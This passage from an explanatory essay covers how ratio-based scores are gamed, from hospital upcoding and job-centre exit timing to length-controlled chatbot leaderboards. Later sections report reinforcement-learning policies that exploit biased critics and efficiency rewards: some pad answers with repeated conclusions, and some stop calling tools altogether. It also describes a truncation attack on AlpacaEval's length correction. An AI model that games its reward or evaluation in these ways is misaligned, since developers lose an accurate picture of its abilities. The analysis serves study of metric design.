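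Verma advises switching to sequence averaging when answers get longer but accuracy stays flat. That could help if the right answers are getting longer. If the wrong answers are, the switch would weaken the penalty on them, so a developer should measure the length of right and wrong answers separately before switching.

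## Dividing by an expected result: risk adjustment and length-adjusted scores

Dividing deaths by patients corrects for a hospital's size, but not for how sick its patients are when they arrive. Health authorities therefore often divide by the number of deaths they would expect among patients like these, which is known as risk adjustment:

1. Staff record each patient's age and medical conditions.
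2. A statistical model, fitted to the records of many hospitals, turns each record into a predicted probability of death.
3. The authority adds up a hospital's probabilities to get its expected deaths.
4. It divides the deaths that occurred by the expected deaths.

Suppose a hospital operates on 400 patients and a risk model gives each a 2% chance of dying, so 8 deaths are expected. If 10 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 10/8, or 1.25, which is worse than expected. Now suppose staff add chronic lung disease to 150 of the records, and the model raises those patients' risk to 4%. Expected deaths rise to 11 and the ratio falls to 10/11, or 0.91, so the hospital looks better than expected with the same 10 deaths.

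Every added condition raises the denominator, expected deaths, without changing the numerator, actual deaths, so the ratio always improves. But when the authority refits its model to the new records, expected deaths across all hospitals again add up to actual deaths. Hospitals that record more conditions then gain at the expense of those that record as they always did.

### Report cards for surgeons

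New York State began collecting risk-adjusted results for heart surgery in 1989. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, officials gave the results to the New York Times in 1990 with the hospitals numbered instead of named. The names came out the next day, and figures for individual surgeons followed after a lawsuit.

Surgeons had a lot to lose from a low rating. According to MDedge, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard examined the data from 1989 to 2002 and found that surgeons with low ratings were more likely to retire or stop practicing, although the ratings did not shift patients from one hospital to another.

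The hospitals themselves reported the risk factors. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Green and Wintfeld compared records from 1989 and 1991. The share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients are unlikely to have become that much sicker in two years. Green and Wintfeld estimated that the additional risk factors explained 41% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate.

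That leaves more than half of the fall to explain. A study of patients aged 65 and over, summarized in California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, found that New York's results improved significantly faster than the national average once the program began, and that by 1992 the state had the country's lowest risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery. So some of the improvement was probably real, unless surgeons had started operating on healthier people.

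### Better recording and false recording

Some of the newly recorded lung disease in New York was surely real, because hospitals had little reason to write it down before 1989. Staff might also have started recording disease too mild to affect the operation, or disease the patient didn't have. The formula treats all of these cases alike. Only a check against charts or test results can tell them apart, and a rise in recorded illness is not evidence of fraud.

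Readmission penalties show how a score can improve through recording alone. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with an expected number based on patients' diagnoses. Around the time the penalties became law, new electronic standards let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody et al., 2019) found that accounting for this change reduced the estimated fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions by 48%. The added diagnoses didn't have to be false, because many patients had more conditions than the old form had room for.

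The Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio, which divides observed deaths by expected deaths at English hospitals, makes an allowance for patients coded as receiving palliative care, many of whom are dying. If the code raises a patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to 60%, it adds half an expected death to the denominator. A hospital with many dying patients needs that allowance, but a hospital can also lower its ratio by using the code too freely. The official indicator that the National Health Service introduced in 2011 makes no such allowance. The service publishes each hospital's rate of palliative coding next to the indicator so readers can judge for themselves.

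The largest sums are at stake in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover older Americans. The fee for each member rises with the member's risk score, which depends on diagnoses the insurer submits. An insurer's costs divided by its fees is therefore another observed-to-expected ratio, and the insurer supplies the diagnoses used to calculate the denominator.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. Because healthier people may prefer private plans, the study measured how a county's average risk score changed as more residents joined those plans, rather than comparing the two groups directly. Switching insurers shouldn't change a county's health, so a rise in its average score suggests a difference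 in coding. The University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as those that doctors own.

In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that this coding would cost about $40 billion that year, even after the government cuts every plan's scores by 5.9% to allow for heavier coding. A uniform cut is too small for the most aggressive insurers and too large for the most restrained.

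Neither estimate shows how many of the diagnoses were false. Courts and prosecutors deal with that question case by case. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnoses, including some that doctors had added to records after patient visits. The settlement included no finding of liability.

### Why not drop the adjustment

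In the university's account, Michael Geruso still calls risk adjustment necessary, because insurers would otherwise design plans only for cheap, healthy members. Surgeons would have a similar incentive if the state published unadjusted death rates, since any patient with an above-average risk of dying would threaten a surgeon's rating.

Adjustment weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Take a surgeon with O deaths and E expected deaths, and a new patient whose record predicts a risk p but whose true risk is q. On average, operating adds q to O and p to E, so it lowers the surgeon's ratio only if

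q/p < O/E

If a surgeon's ratio is 1, a patient whose predicted and true risks are both 10% leaves it unchanged on average. A frail-looking patient with a predicted risk of 4% but a true risk of 8% raises it on average, so the surgeon has a reason to avoid that patient. The surgeon gains by choosing patients who are healthier than their records show.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found signs of such selection in *Is More Information Better?* They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published risk-adjusted results for surgeons, with states that did not. They measured illness by patients' hospital care in the year before the operation, which did not depend on what surgeons reported. After the report cards came out, bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients relative to other states, and outcomes got worse for sicker heart patients. This happened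 despite the risk adjustment, and plain death rates would presumably have made the selection worse, though the study could not test that.

### Length-controlled win rates

Language-model evaluation has a similar problem, with answer length instead of illness. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge tends to favor long answers.

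Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts on each model:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γ )

As in preference optimization, σ turns a number into a probability. θ stands for the model's quality relative to the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdicts. The function tanh levels off, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities:

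100 × average of σ( θ + ψ·γ )

Subtracting the length term inside σ is equivalent to dividing the odds of winning by e^(φ·tanh(Δ/s)), the factor by which length is expected to have raised them. For example, if φ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, that factor is about 2.1, so a 60% chance of winning (odds of 1.5) becomes a 41% chance (odds of 0.70).

To find out how easily a developer could game the score, Dubois and colleagues told each model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how far each win rate moved between the concise prompt and the detailed one:

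| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrank from 41 points to 10. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from the concise prompt to the detailed one, down from 15 before the correction. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

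*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. By changing only the limits, the researchers moved its length-controlled win rate, which is meant to correct for length, between 23% and 29%. At the best length, this small model scored about as well as Mistral Medium. The researchers argue that the right length is often undefined until the user specifies it, so no later correction can recover it.

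### Making failures look like short answers

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to attack their own correction. They took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

The attack works because the short answers are also the ones that lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes them. A surgeon would get the same effect by recording a grave illness for every patient who died. In response, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before attributing them to length. That lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

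"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its method with two alternatives. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. The paper measures sensitivity to prompts as the spread in win rates across three prompts, relative to the size of those win rates.

| Score | Correlation with users' votes | Sensitivity to prompts | Points gained by truncation |
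|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Plain division resisted the attack better than the regression did. Its divisor follows a fixed rule, whereas the regression estimates φ from the answers of the model it is scoring. A hospital has less power over its score than that model does. It can change its own records but can hardly change the weight of each condition, which comes from many hospitals' patients.

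### Adjusting for something the scored party chose

A patient's age is safe to adjust for because no hospital can change it. A diagnosis is riskier because the hospital reports it. Length is riskier still in one respect, because it is part of the answer that the judge is evaluating. The closest medical equivalent is an infection that a patient catches on the ward. Counting that infection as a risk factor raises expected deaths and excuses the hospital for its own failure. In general, an adjusted score is open to gaming whenever the scored party chose what the adjustment is based on.

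Length is much safer to adjust for than a diagnosis in another respect. A program can count tokens exactly, so a model can change the adjustment only by changing its answer, and users will see the result. A hospital can raise its expected deaths on paper without changing how it treats any patient. Auditing records is therefore essential in health care but would be pointless for length. The estimated effect of length on the score needs checking instead.

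That estimate can be wrong even when nobody is gaming it. Suppose a model writes at length only when a question needs a full explanation, and those answers are good. Length and quality then rise together, and a regression may attribute to length an effect that is due to quality.

### Adjusted leaderboards since 2024

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adopted a similar correction for votes by real users, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. A regression turns the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024, the site added terms to the regression for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists (LMSYS, 2024).

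The length term is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 on this scale for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The site estimates a single effect of length from the votes on all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each model, so a single developer has much less influence over the site's estimate.

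Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. They also warn that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the correction would take away credit the model had earned. They hoped to run randomized trials to settle such cases.

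This approach is still in use, although AlpacaEval is no longer central to chat evaluation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected scores for models that search the web, because it noticed that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 the site added two corrections for votes in a new kind of comparison. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

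The model controls neither of those factors, so correcting for them is much safer than correcting for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time, all of which developers can influence.

### Taking length out of a reward

An error in the correction matters more in a reward than on a leaderboard, because a reward affects every training update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests training the reward model to ignore length, or using a regression afterwards to remove the effect of length, as alternatives to dividing a reward by length.

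*CoLD* (2025) lists several versions of the second approach. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount per token. Another subtracts the average score of answers of about the same length. If answers of around 300 tokens average 0.6, an answer of that length that scores 0.7 gets a reward of 0.1.

Subtracting a local average lets a policy gain by moving to lengths where other answers score poorly. Suppose most of the very short answers in the sample are refusals, with an average score of 0.2. A mediocre short answer scoring 0.5 then keeps 0.3, three times as much as the better answer of 300 tokens. Under risk adjustment, a surgeon gains in a similar way by choosing patients who are healthier than their records suggest.

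*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to compare finished models. It first rescales each answer's reward and length by the average and spread of a reference model's answers to the same prompt. It then fits a straight line,

reward = k·length + b

to all the answers from the model under test, and subtracts k·length. By construction, the corrected reward has no linear relationship with length. But like AlpacaEval's φ, k comes from the answers of the model it is correcting. If that model writes its longest answers where it has the most useful things to say, k will be too large and the correction will penalize it for them.

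The policy can also determine what counts as a normal length. Nohara and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the reward for a right answer by

1 − α·σ( (ℓ − m)/s )

where ℓ is the answer's length, α sets the strength of the penalty, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the policy's own right answers to that question. This spares hard questions, which need longer answers. It also means that if every right answer doubled in length, no penalty would change, because ℓ − m and s would both double. The policy is unlikely to exploit this, however, because training compares answers to the same question, and within that group a shorter right answer always earns more.

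### What training on an adjusted reward should do

Suppose a reward model gives an answer the score q + g(ℓ), where q is what the answer deserves and g(ℓ) is the bias due to its length. The developer estimates the bias as b(ℓ) and subtracts it, so the reward becomes

q + [ g(ℓ) − b(ℓ) ]

If the estimate is perfect, the bracket is zero and length itself doesn't affect the reward. Otherwise, the policy can raise its reward by making its responses longer or shorter, whichever increases the bracket. Suppose the true bias is 0.10 for every 100 tokens. If the developer subtracts 0.07, the policy still gains 0.03 for each 100 tokens it adds. If the developer subtracts 0.13, it gains 0.03 for each 100 tokens it cuts. A partial correction should therefore slow the original drift, and an excessive one should reverse it.

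Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems alongside a critic, a second network that predicts from the text of an answer whether it will be right. They then froze the critic and used its prediction as the only reward.

This critic was biased against long answers. Even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. Long answers were also more often wrong, which justified part of their lower scores. In an early run with no correction, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.

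To separate the bias from the justified part, Li and colleagues measured how the score changed with length among right answers and among wrong answers, then averaged the two curves. In four runs, they subtracted none, some or all of this average from the score. The strength in the table is how much the subtracted amount varied among answers to the same question, divided by the gap in score between right and wrong ones. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

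| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (none) | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% (whole curve) | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

As predicted, the drift shrank and then reversed as the correction grew. If the curve had matched the bias, subtracting all of it should have left length unchanged, but answers grew by a third. One likely reason is that no single curve could match the bias. After a similar correction, longer answers still scored lower among right answers but higher among wrong ones. The evidence is limited because there was only one run at each strength, and the runs with stronger corrections lasted longer, which gave them more time to drift.

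The run with the whole curve reached the highest accuracy in the paper, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary training on checked answers, but its accuracy then fell below its starting level. By the end, 97% of its answers hit the 5,120-token limit. They had filled up with repeated conclusions, and the average number of times an answer stated its final result rose from 1.8 at the start to 68 at step 250. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems throughout, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem, but tests on new problems did. In a fifth run, which used GRPO's method of dividing by the spread of rewards, answers reached the limit even sooner.

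Li and colleagues stopped the drift by giving an answer a reward of 1 if its corrected score was above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so a small gain from length changed the reward only if it raised the score above the cutoff. In three runs of at least 310 steps, length stayed within 13% of where it began. After 300 steps, one of these models averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a model trained on checked answers. With the cutoff but no length correction, answers still became 20% shorter in 100 steps.

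Even with both, the reward slowly came to overstate accuracy. By step 300, the share of answers above the cutoff was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were right, compared with a gap of 0.5 to 1 point at the start. The critic still ranked answers as well as before, but the cutoff was based on the starting model's answers and didn't suit the later ones. Health authorities have to refit their models for the same reason.

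The critic in this experiment preferred short answers, while many chat reward models prefer long ones. The algebra is the same, but nobody seems to have varied the strength of the correction for a chat model in this way. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* provides the closest evidence. It trained two Llama models for a single pass through the data, using reward models designed to ignore length, and reports no loss of reasoning or knowledge. But in the mathematics experiment, the run with the whole curve improved until step 110 before declining, so the problem may not appear in a short run.

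## Choosing when, and for whom, exposure is counted

Some denominators count exposure, such as people enrolled in a program, days with a medical device in place, times a website showed an item, or actions a software agent took. Each count needs a start, an end, and a rule for who or what to include. If the party being scored chooses any of these, it can raise its score while reporting only true figures.

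### Job-training centers and the date of exit

From 1982, the Job Training Partnership Act funded training for poor Americans through more than 620 local centers. A center that beat its target received a modest budget increase. The center chose the day each trainee officially left. The most important measure was the number of trainees who had a job on that day, divided by the number who left that year.

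*Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that some centers used that choice under an earlier program to keep trainees enrolled for two or three years after last contact, which kept the unemployed ones out of the count. The Department of Labor responded by requiring centers to close the case of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

Centers then timed when they closed cases within the 90 days to raise their employment rates. On average, they closed a case at the end of training if the trainee had a job, as soon as work began if the trainee found a job later, and on the last permitted day otherwise. These trainees changed jobs often, so a person who worked for only a week could count as a success if the center closed the case that week. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centers had recorded them on the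 last day of training.

Some of that difference reflects real jobs that took a few weeks to find. Centers' behavior at the end of the fiscal year is harder to defend. Suppose a center has a target of 64% and has closed 80 cases, 52 of them with jobs, for a rate of 65%. It also has ten unemployed trainees who have finished training. Closing their cases now would lower the rate to 52/90, or 58%, and the center would lose its award, so it waits until the new fiscal year. A center at 80% could close all ten cases and still be at 71%. A center at 50% will miss the target either way, so it can close them too and start the next year without them. Courty and Marschke found that centers closed such cases sooner when they were far above or far below their targets.

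In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the same economists found that the centers that did this most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. They think watching the caseload for the right moment took staff time away from training people. Weaker centers may also have had more need to time trainees' exits, which would produce the same correlation.

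In 1990 the department began replacing the exit-day measures with employment and earnings over the following three months. Courty and Marschke later asked administrators how they had responded. Nine of the eleven who answered said case managers now monitored people until the three months were up. Some centers paid for childcare or transport in that period, or pressed employers to keep the person on. All of them stopped contact after the third month. The current federal measures cover employment and earnings even later, in the second quarter after exit (U.S. Department of Labor, 2024).

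Centers also chose whom to admit. Barnow and Smith (2004) concluded in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* that performance measures had encouraged centers to pick people likely to do well, with little sign that the measures had made training more beneficial. But Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that when the rules made a demographic group more rewarding to serve, caseworkers admitted more of its members, including weaker performers.

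### Pupils outside the test pool

A school judged on its pass rate can gain by exempting pupils who are likely to fail, much as British GP practices gained by excepting patients. It can do this without falsifying anything, because whether a struggling pupil has a learning disability is often a matter of judgment.

Florida introduced a statewide test in 1996–97 and used it to identify failing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count towards a school's result. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) used 4.3 million yearly records of pupils in six large counties from 1991 to 1999. They compared each pupil's classification before and after the test began, which removes fixed differences between pupils.

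Figlio and Getzler's largest estimate is that testing raised the chance of an exempt classification by 5.6 percentage points, when the average rate was 8.9%. That is hard to reconcile with the raw rate, which was already climbing before the test, from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in 1995–96, and rose only to 10.8% by 1998–99. After allowing for separate trends among poorer and better-off pupils, they found an increase of 0.9 points for better-off pupils and a further 3.9 points for those eligible for free school lunches. In the two counties that also had earlier test scores, the corresponding figures were 1.2 and 1.6.

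The timing by grade is more convincing. Fourth grade was the first in which results had consequences for the school. Among poorer pupils not classified as disabled in third grade, the share in an exempt category a year later rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. There was no detectable change for pupils moving into second, third or fifth grade. If schools had simply become more willing to diagnose disabilities, the share would have risen in those grades too.

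Julie Cullen and Randall Reback studied Texas, where a school's rating jumped when its pass rate crossed a cutoff. They compared schools and groups of pupils for which exempting a pupil from the test would make more or less difference to the rating, and found that schools exempted pupils strategically to a moderate extent.

Florida schools responded differently to a later threat, reclassifying few extra weak pupils into special education. From 1999, pupils could use a publicly funded voucher to leave schools with repeated failing grades. By then, every special-education pupil in the state could also take a voucher elsewhere, so a school that reclassified a pupil risked losing the pupil and the funding.

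### Spending per patient

Medicare lets groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organizations, keep part of the savings if their spending per patient falls below a benchmark. Medicare assigns each patient to the organization whose doctors provide most of the patient's primary care. An organization can therefore drop a doctor to change which patients count toward its average.

Suppose 10,000 patients cost an average of $12,000 a year, and 100 of them cost $100,000 each. If the doctors who treat those 100 leave, the average falls 7%, to $11,111, although nobody's care has become cheaper. Adjusting the benchmark for patients' illnesses removes some of this gain, but only to the extent that it predicts who will be expensive.

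Researchers disagree about how much this happens. *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit* (Adam Markovitz and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors with the costliest patients had a 30.4% chance of leaving the program, compared with 13.8% for a typical doctor. An ordinary comparison showed savings of $118 per patient per quarter, but the savings disappeared under a method designed to cancel out selective departures. The ordinary comparison also implied that joining the program prevented hip fractures, which suggests that the remaining patients were healthier.

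Michael McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Savings or Selection?*, found no evidence that changes in patient populations explained the program's savings through 2015, or that organizations had systematically manipulated their lists of doctors. The two studies' findings are partly compatible, since doctors with expensive patients may leave by choice. But they conflict on whether the savings were real, and the answer depends on which statistical method one trusts.

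### When fewer catheters look worse

Dividing by exposure can also penalize a hospital for preventing infections. Hospitals commonly report infections caused by urinary catheters per 1,000 catheter-days. The best way to prevent these infections is to remove catheters that patients don't need, but this also shrinks the denominator, so the reported rate can rise even when the number of infections falls.

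Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient-days and 4,000 catheter-days a month. Half the catheter-days are unnecessary and involve fairly healthy patients, who get one infection per 1,000 catheter-days. The other half involve sicker patients, who get four per 1,000.

| | Infections | Catheter-days | Per 1,000 catheter-days | Per 10,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
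| Unneeded catheters removed | 8 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Better care of the remaining catheters too | 6 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 6 |

Removing the unneeded catheters prevents two infections but raises the reported rate by 60%, because the catheter days it eliminates had a below-average risk of infection. Even if the hospital then cuts infections among the sicker patients by a quarter, the rate is still higher than at the start. A hospital trying only to lower this rate would leave catheters in its healthiest patients.

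Dividing by patient-days gives the right answer here, and Mohamad Fakih and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2012. But this measure does not show how well a hospital's staff insert and maintain catheters, which was the purpose of the rate per catheter-day. Using both rates would distinguish a hospital with careless staff from one that has stopped using unnecessary catheters.

### Clicks per showing

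Recommendation systems are often scored by clicks divided by the number of times they show an item. Suppose a system could show an item to 1,000 visitors, of whom 50 would click with probability 40%, 200 with probability 10%, and 750 with probability 2%.

| Shown to | Expected clicks | Clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55 | 5.5% |
| The 250 likeliest | 40 | 16% |
| The 50 likeliest | 20 | 40% |

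The ratio is highest when the system shows the item only to the people most likely to click, many of whom might have found it anyway. The ratio also gives the system no incentive to show the item to people whose tastes are unknown.

This works only if the system can decide how many showings there are. If it must fill one slot for each of the 1,000 visitors, the total is fixed, and withholding one item means showing another. The incentive to withhold items returns when the system may leave a slot empty, or when each item has its own ratio and its owner chooses the audience.

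### A divisor that prevents gaming

Before changing how it chooses items, a website can estimate from old logs how a new policy would have done. The logs show results only for the items that the old policy chose, so the usual method gives each logged example a weight,

w = π(y) / p

where p is the probability with which the old policy chose item y for that visitor, and π(y) is the probability under the new one. The estimated reward is the sum of w·r over the log, divided by the number of examples n, where r is the reward that followed.

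If the old policy chose between two items by tossing a coin and the new one would always choose the item in the log, the logged example gets a weight of 2 because it also represents a similar visitor who happened to see the other item. Over many visitors the weights average 1, provided the new policy was chosen without using the log.

Training breaks that condition because it searches for the policy that scores best on this log. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims called the result propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). For example, four visitors might each be shown one of two items at random, with rewards of −1, −2, −2 and −3, which could represent complaints.

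| New policy | Weights | Sum of w·r, divided by 4 | Sum of w·r, divided by sum of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random, as before | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Always chooses the logged item | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Never chooses the logged item | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Chooses it for the first visitor only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Under the ordinary estimate, the best policy avoids every logged example. It scores a perfect 0, although the log contains no evidence about what it would do. Adding 4 to every reward, making them 3, 2, 2 and 1, would make the ordinary estimate favor always choosing the logged item instead. That policy would score 4, more than any visitor's actual reward.

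Swaminathan and Joachims divide by the sum of the weights, as in the last column. The result is a weighted average of rewards that visitors produced, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every policy's estimate, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Dividing by the total weight helps here because that total has no value in itself. It should equal the number of examples, and any difference is due to chance in what was logged. The ordinary estimate has a fixed denominator, n, but the policy can inflate or shrink the numerator by changing the total weight. Dividing by the total weight instead cancels this change, because doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. An answer's length is different because adding words changes what the reader gets.

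However, the policy still controls the new divisor, so it can score −1, the best reward in the log, by putting all its weight on the luckiest example, as the last row of the table shows. Swaminathan and Joachims limit this by penalizing the estimate's variance, which is usually large when a few examples carry most of the weight. In their tests on four classification datasets, training with the divisor gave better policies than training without it.

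### Correct answers per tool call

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Every call takes time and costs money. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed measuring "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. An agent that stops calling tools drives the divisor towards zero, so a few correct guesses can give it a very high score.

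Their training reward, OTC, is not this ratio. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on m, the number of calls made, and n, the fewest calls that any correct attempt at the question has needed so far. When n is above zero, the factor is

sin( π·m/(m + n) )

This equals 1 when m = n and 0.87 when m is twice n. A wrong answer receives no reward, however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead of multiplying them, the model got more reward by making fewer calls, without answering correctly.

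The weak point is n, which comes from the model's own attempts and can only fall. One lucky guess without a search sets it to zero for that question. After that, with the settings for search, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 without a search and 0.87 with one. Searching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 15%, for example from 50% to 58%.

The first results were mixed. On a set of factual questions, one version of the method cut a 3-billion-parameter model's calls from 1.74 to 1.01 per question. Productivity rose by half, but accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. Another version made about as few calls and was more accurate than its baseline. *AdaTIR* (2026) criticizes OTC for a 14.2% loss of accuracy in mathematics, but that figure matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% on a 30-problem competition, a difference of one problem.

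Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, give a better test. They trained newer Qwen3.5 models with OTC and with a method of their own, then tried them on questions that require combining several facts. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with productivity calculated from the accuracy and the number of calls:

| Test and training | Accuracy | Calls per question | Correct answers per 100 calls |
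|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 45.2% | 2.89 | 16 |
| HotpotQA, OTC | 30.6% | 0.77 | 40 |
| HotpotQA, CARE-PO (low effort) | 44.8% | 1.25 | 36 |
| MuSiQue, none | 21.4% | 6.22 | 3 |
| MuSiQue, OTC | 15.6% | 1.11 | 14 |
| MuSiQue, CARE-PO (low effort) | 19.8% | 2.74 | 7 |

OTC has the highest productivity on both tests, although it reduced the model's correct answers by about a third on one and a quarter on the other. On HotpotQA, CARE-PO cut calls by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy, but it still ranks second by productivity.

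OTC training collapsed with the 27-billion-parameter model but not with the two smaller ones. After step 300, the larger model averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. Once every attempt at a question makes no calls, GRPO can't compare them with one that searched, so training can't reinforce searching even where it would have helped.

Other developers have had the same outcome more directly. *S1-VL* (2026) describes an image-reasoning model whose reward included a score for economical tool use. Making no calls earned a perfect score, and the model stopped using tools. The developers changed the rule so that no calls scored zero, one call earned a perfect score and further calls scored less. The model began using tools again, but the new rule also rewards one call on questions that need none.

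Tool calls can fall to zero for reasons other than an efficiency reward. In *ParaVT* (2026), a video model went from 2.5 calls to none within seven training steps when the reward had no penalty for skipping tools. Efficiency rewards also don't always reduce accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term when training a model to check scientific claims. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests.

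Leaving calls out of the reward can be worse. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent was rewarded for the share of necessary calls it made, with no penalty for extra ones. It made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of its attempts it ran out of calls before answering. The researchers then used an F-score, as in the SimpleQA comparison, but with calls in place of answers. Both extra calls and missing necessary calls now lowered the score, and the agent's average came within 0.1 of the number needed.

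That works when someone has listed the necessary calls in advance. CARE-PO needs only one successful earlier solution to each training question. A language model cuts that solution down to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the question's budget, which stays the same throughout training. The penalty for an attempt is its number of calls divided by this budget. Repeated calls count twice, and failing to find necessary evidence adds to the penalty, so an agent can't lower it by not looking for evidence.

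None of the three models trained this way stopped calling tools. On GAIA, a test of long tasks, the largest model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4% while its calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20 per task. Ye and colleagues also included the earlier solution in each group of attempts for comparison, so the fixed budget may not explain all of these results. The 9-billion-parameter model, which cut its calls the most, became less accurate on all four sets of multi-fact questions.

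## How to test whether a model is working on the denominator

When a ratio improves during training, the check that takes the least work is to look at its numerator and denominator separately. Retraining the model with a different denominator takes the most. Other tests fall in between and need only some extra scoring.

### Splitting the change in score

For any score N/D with both parts above zero,

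change in log(N/D) = change in log N − change in log D

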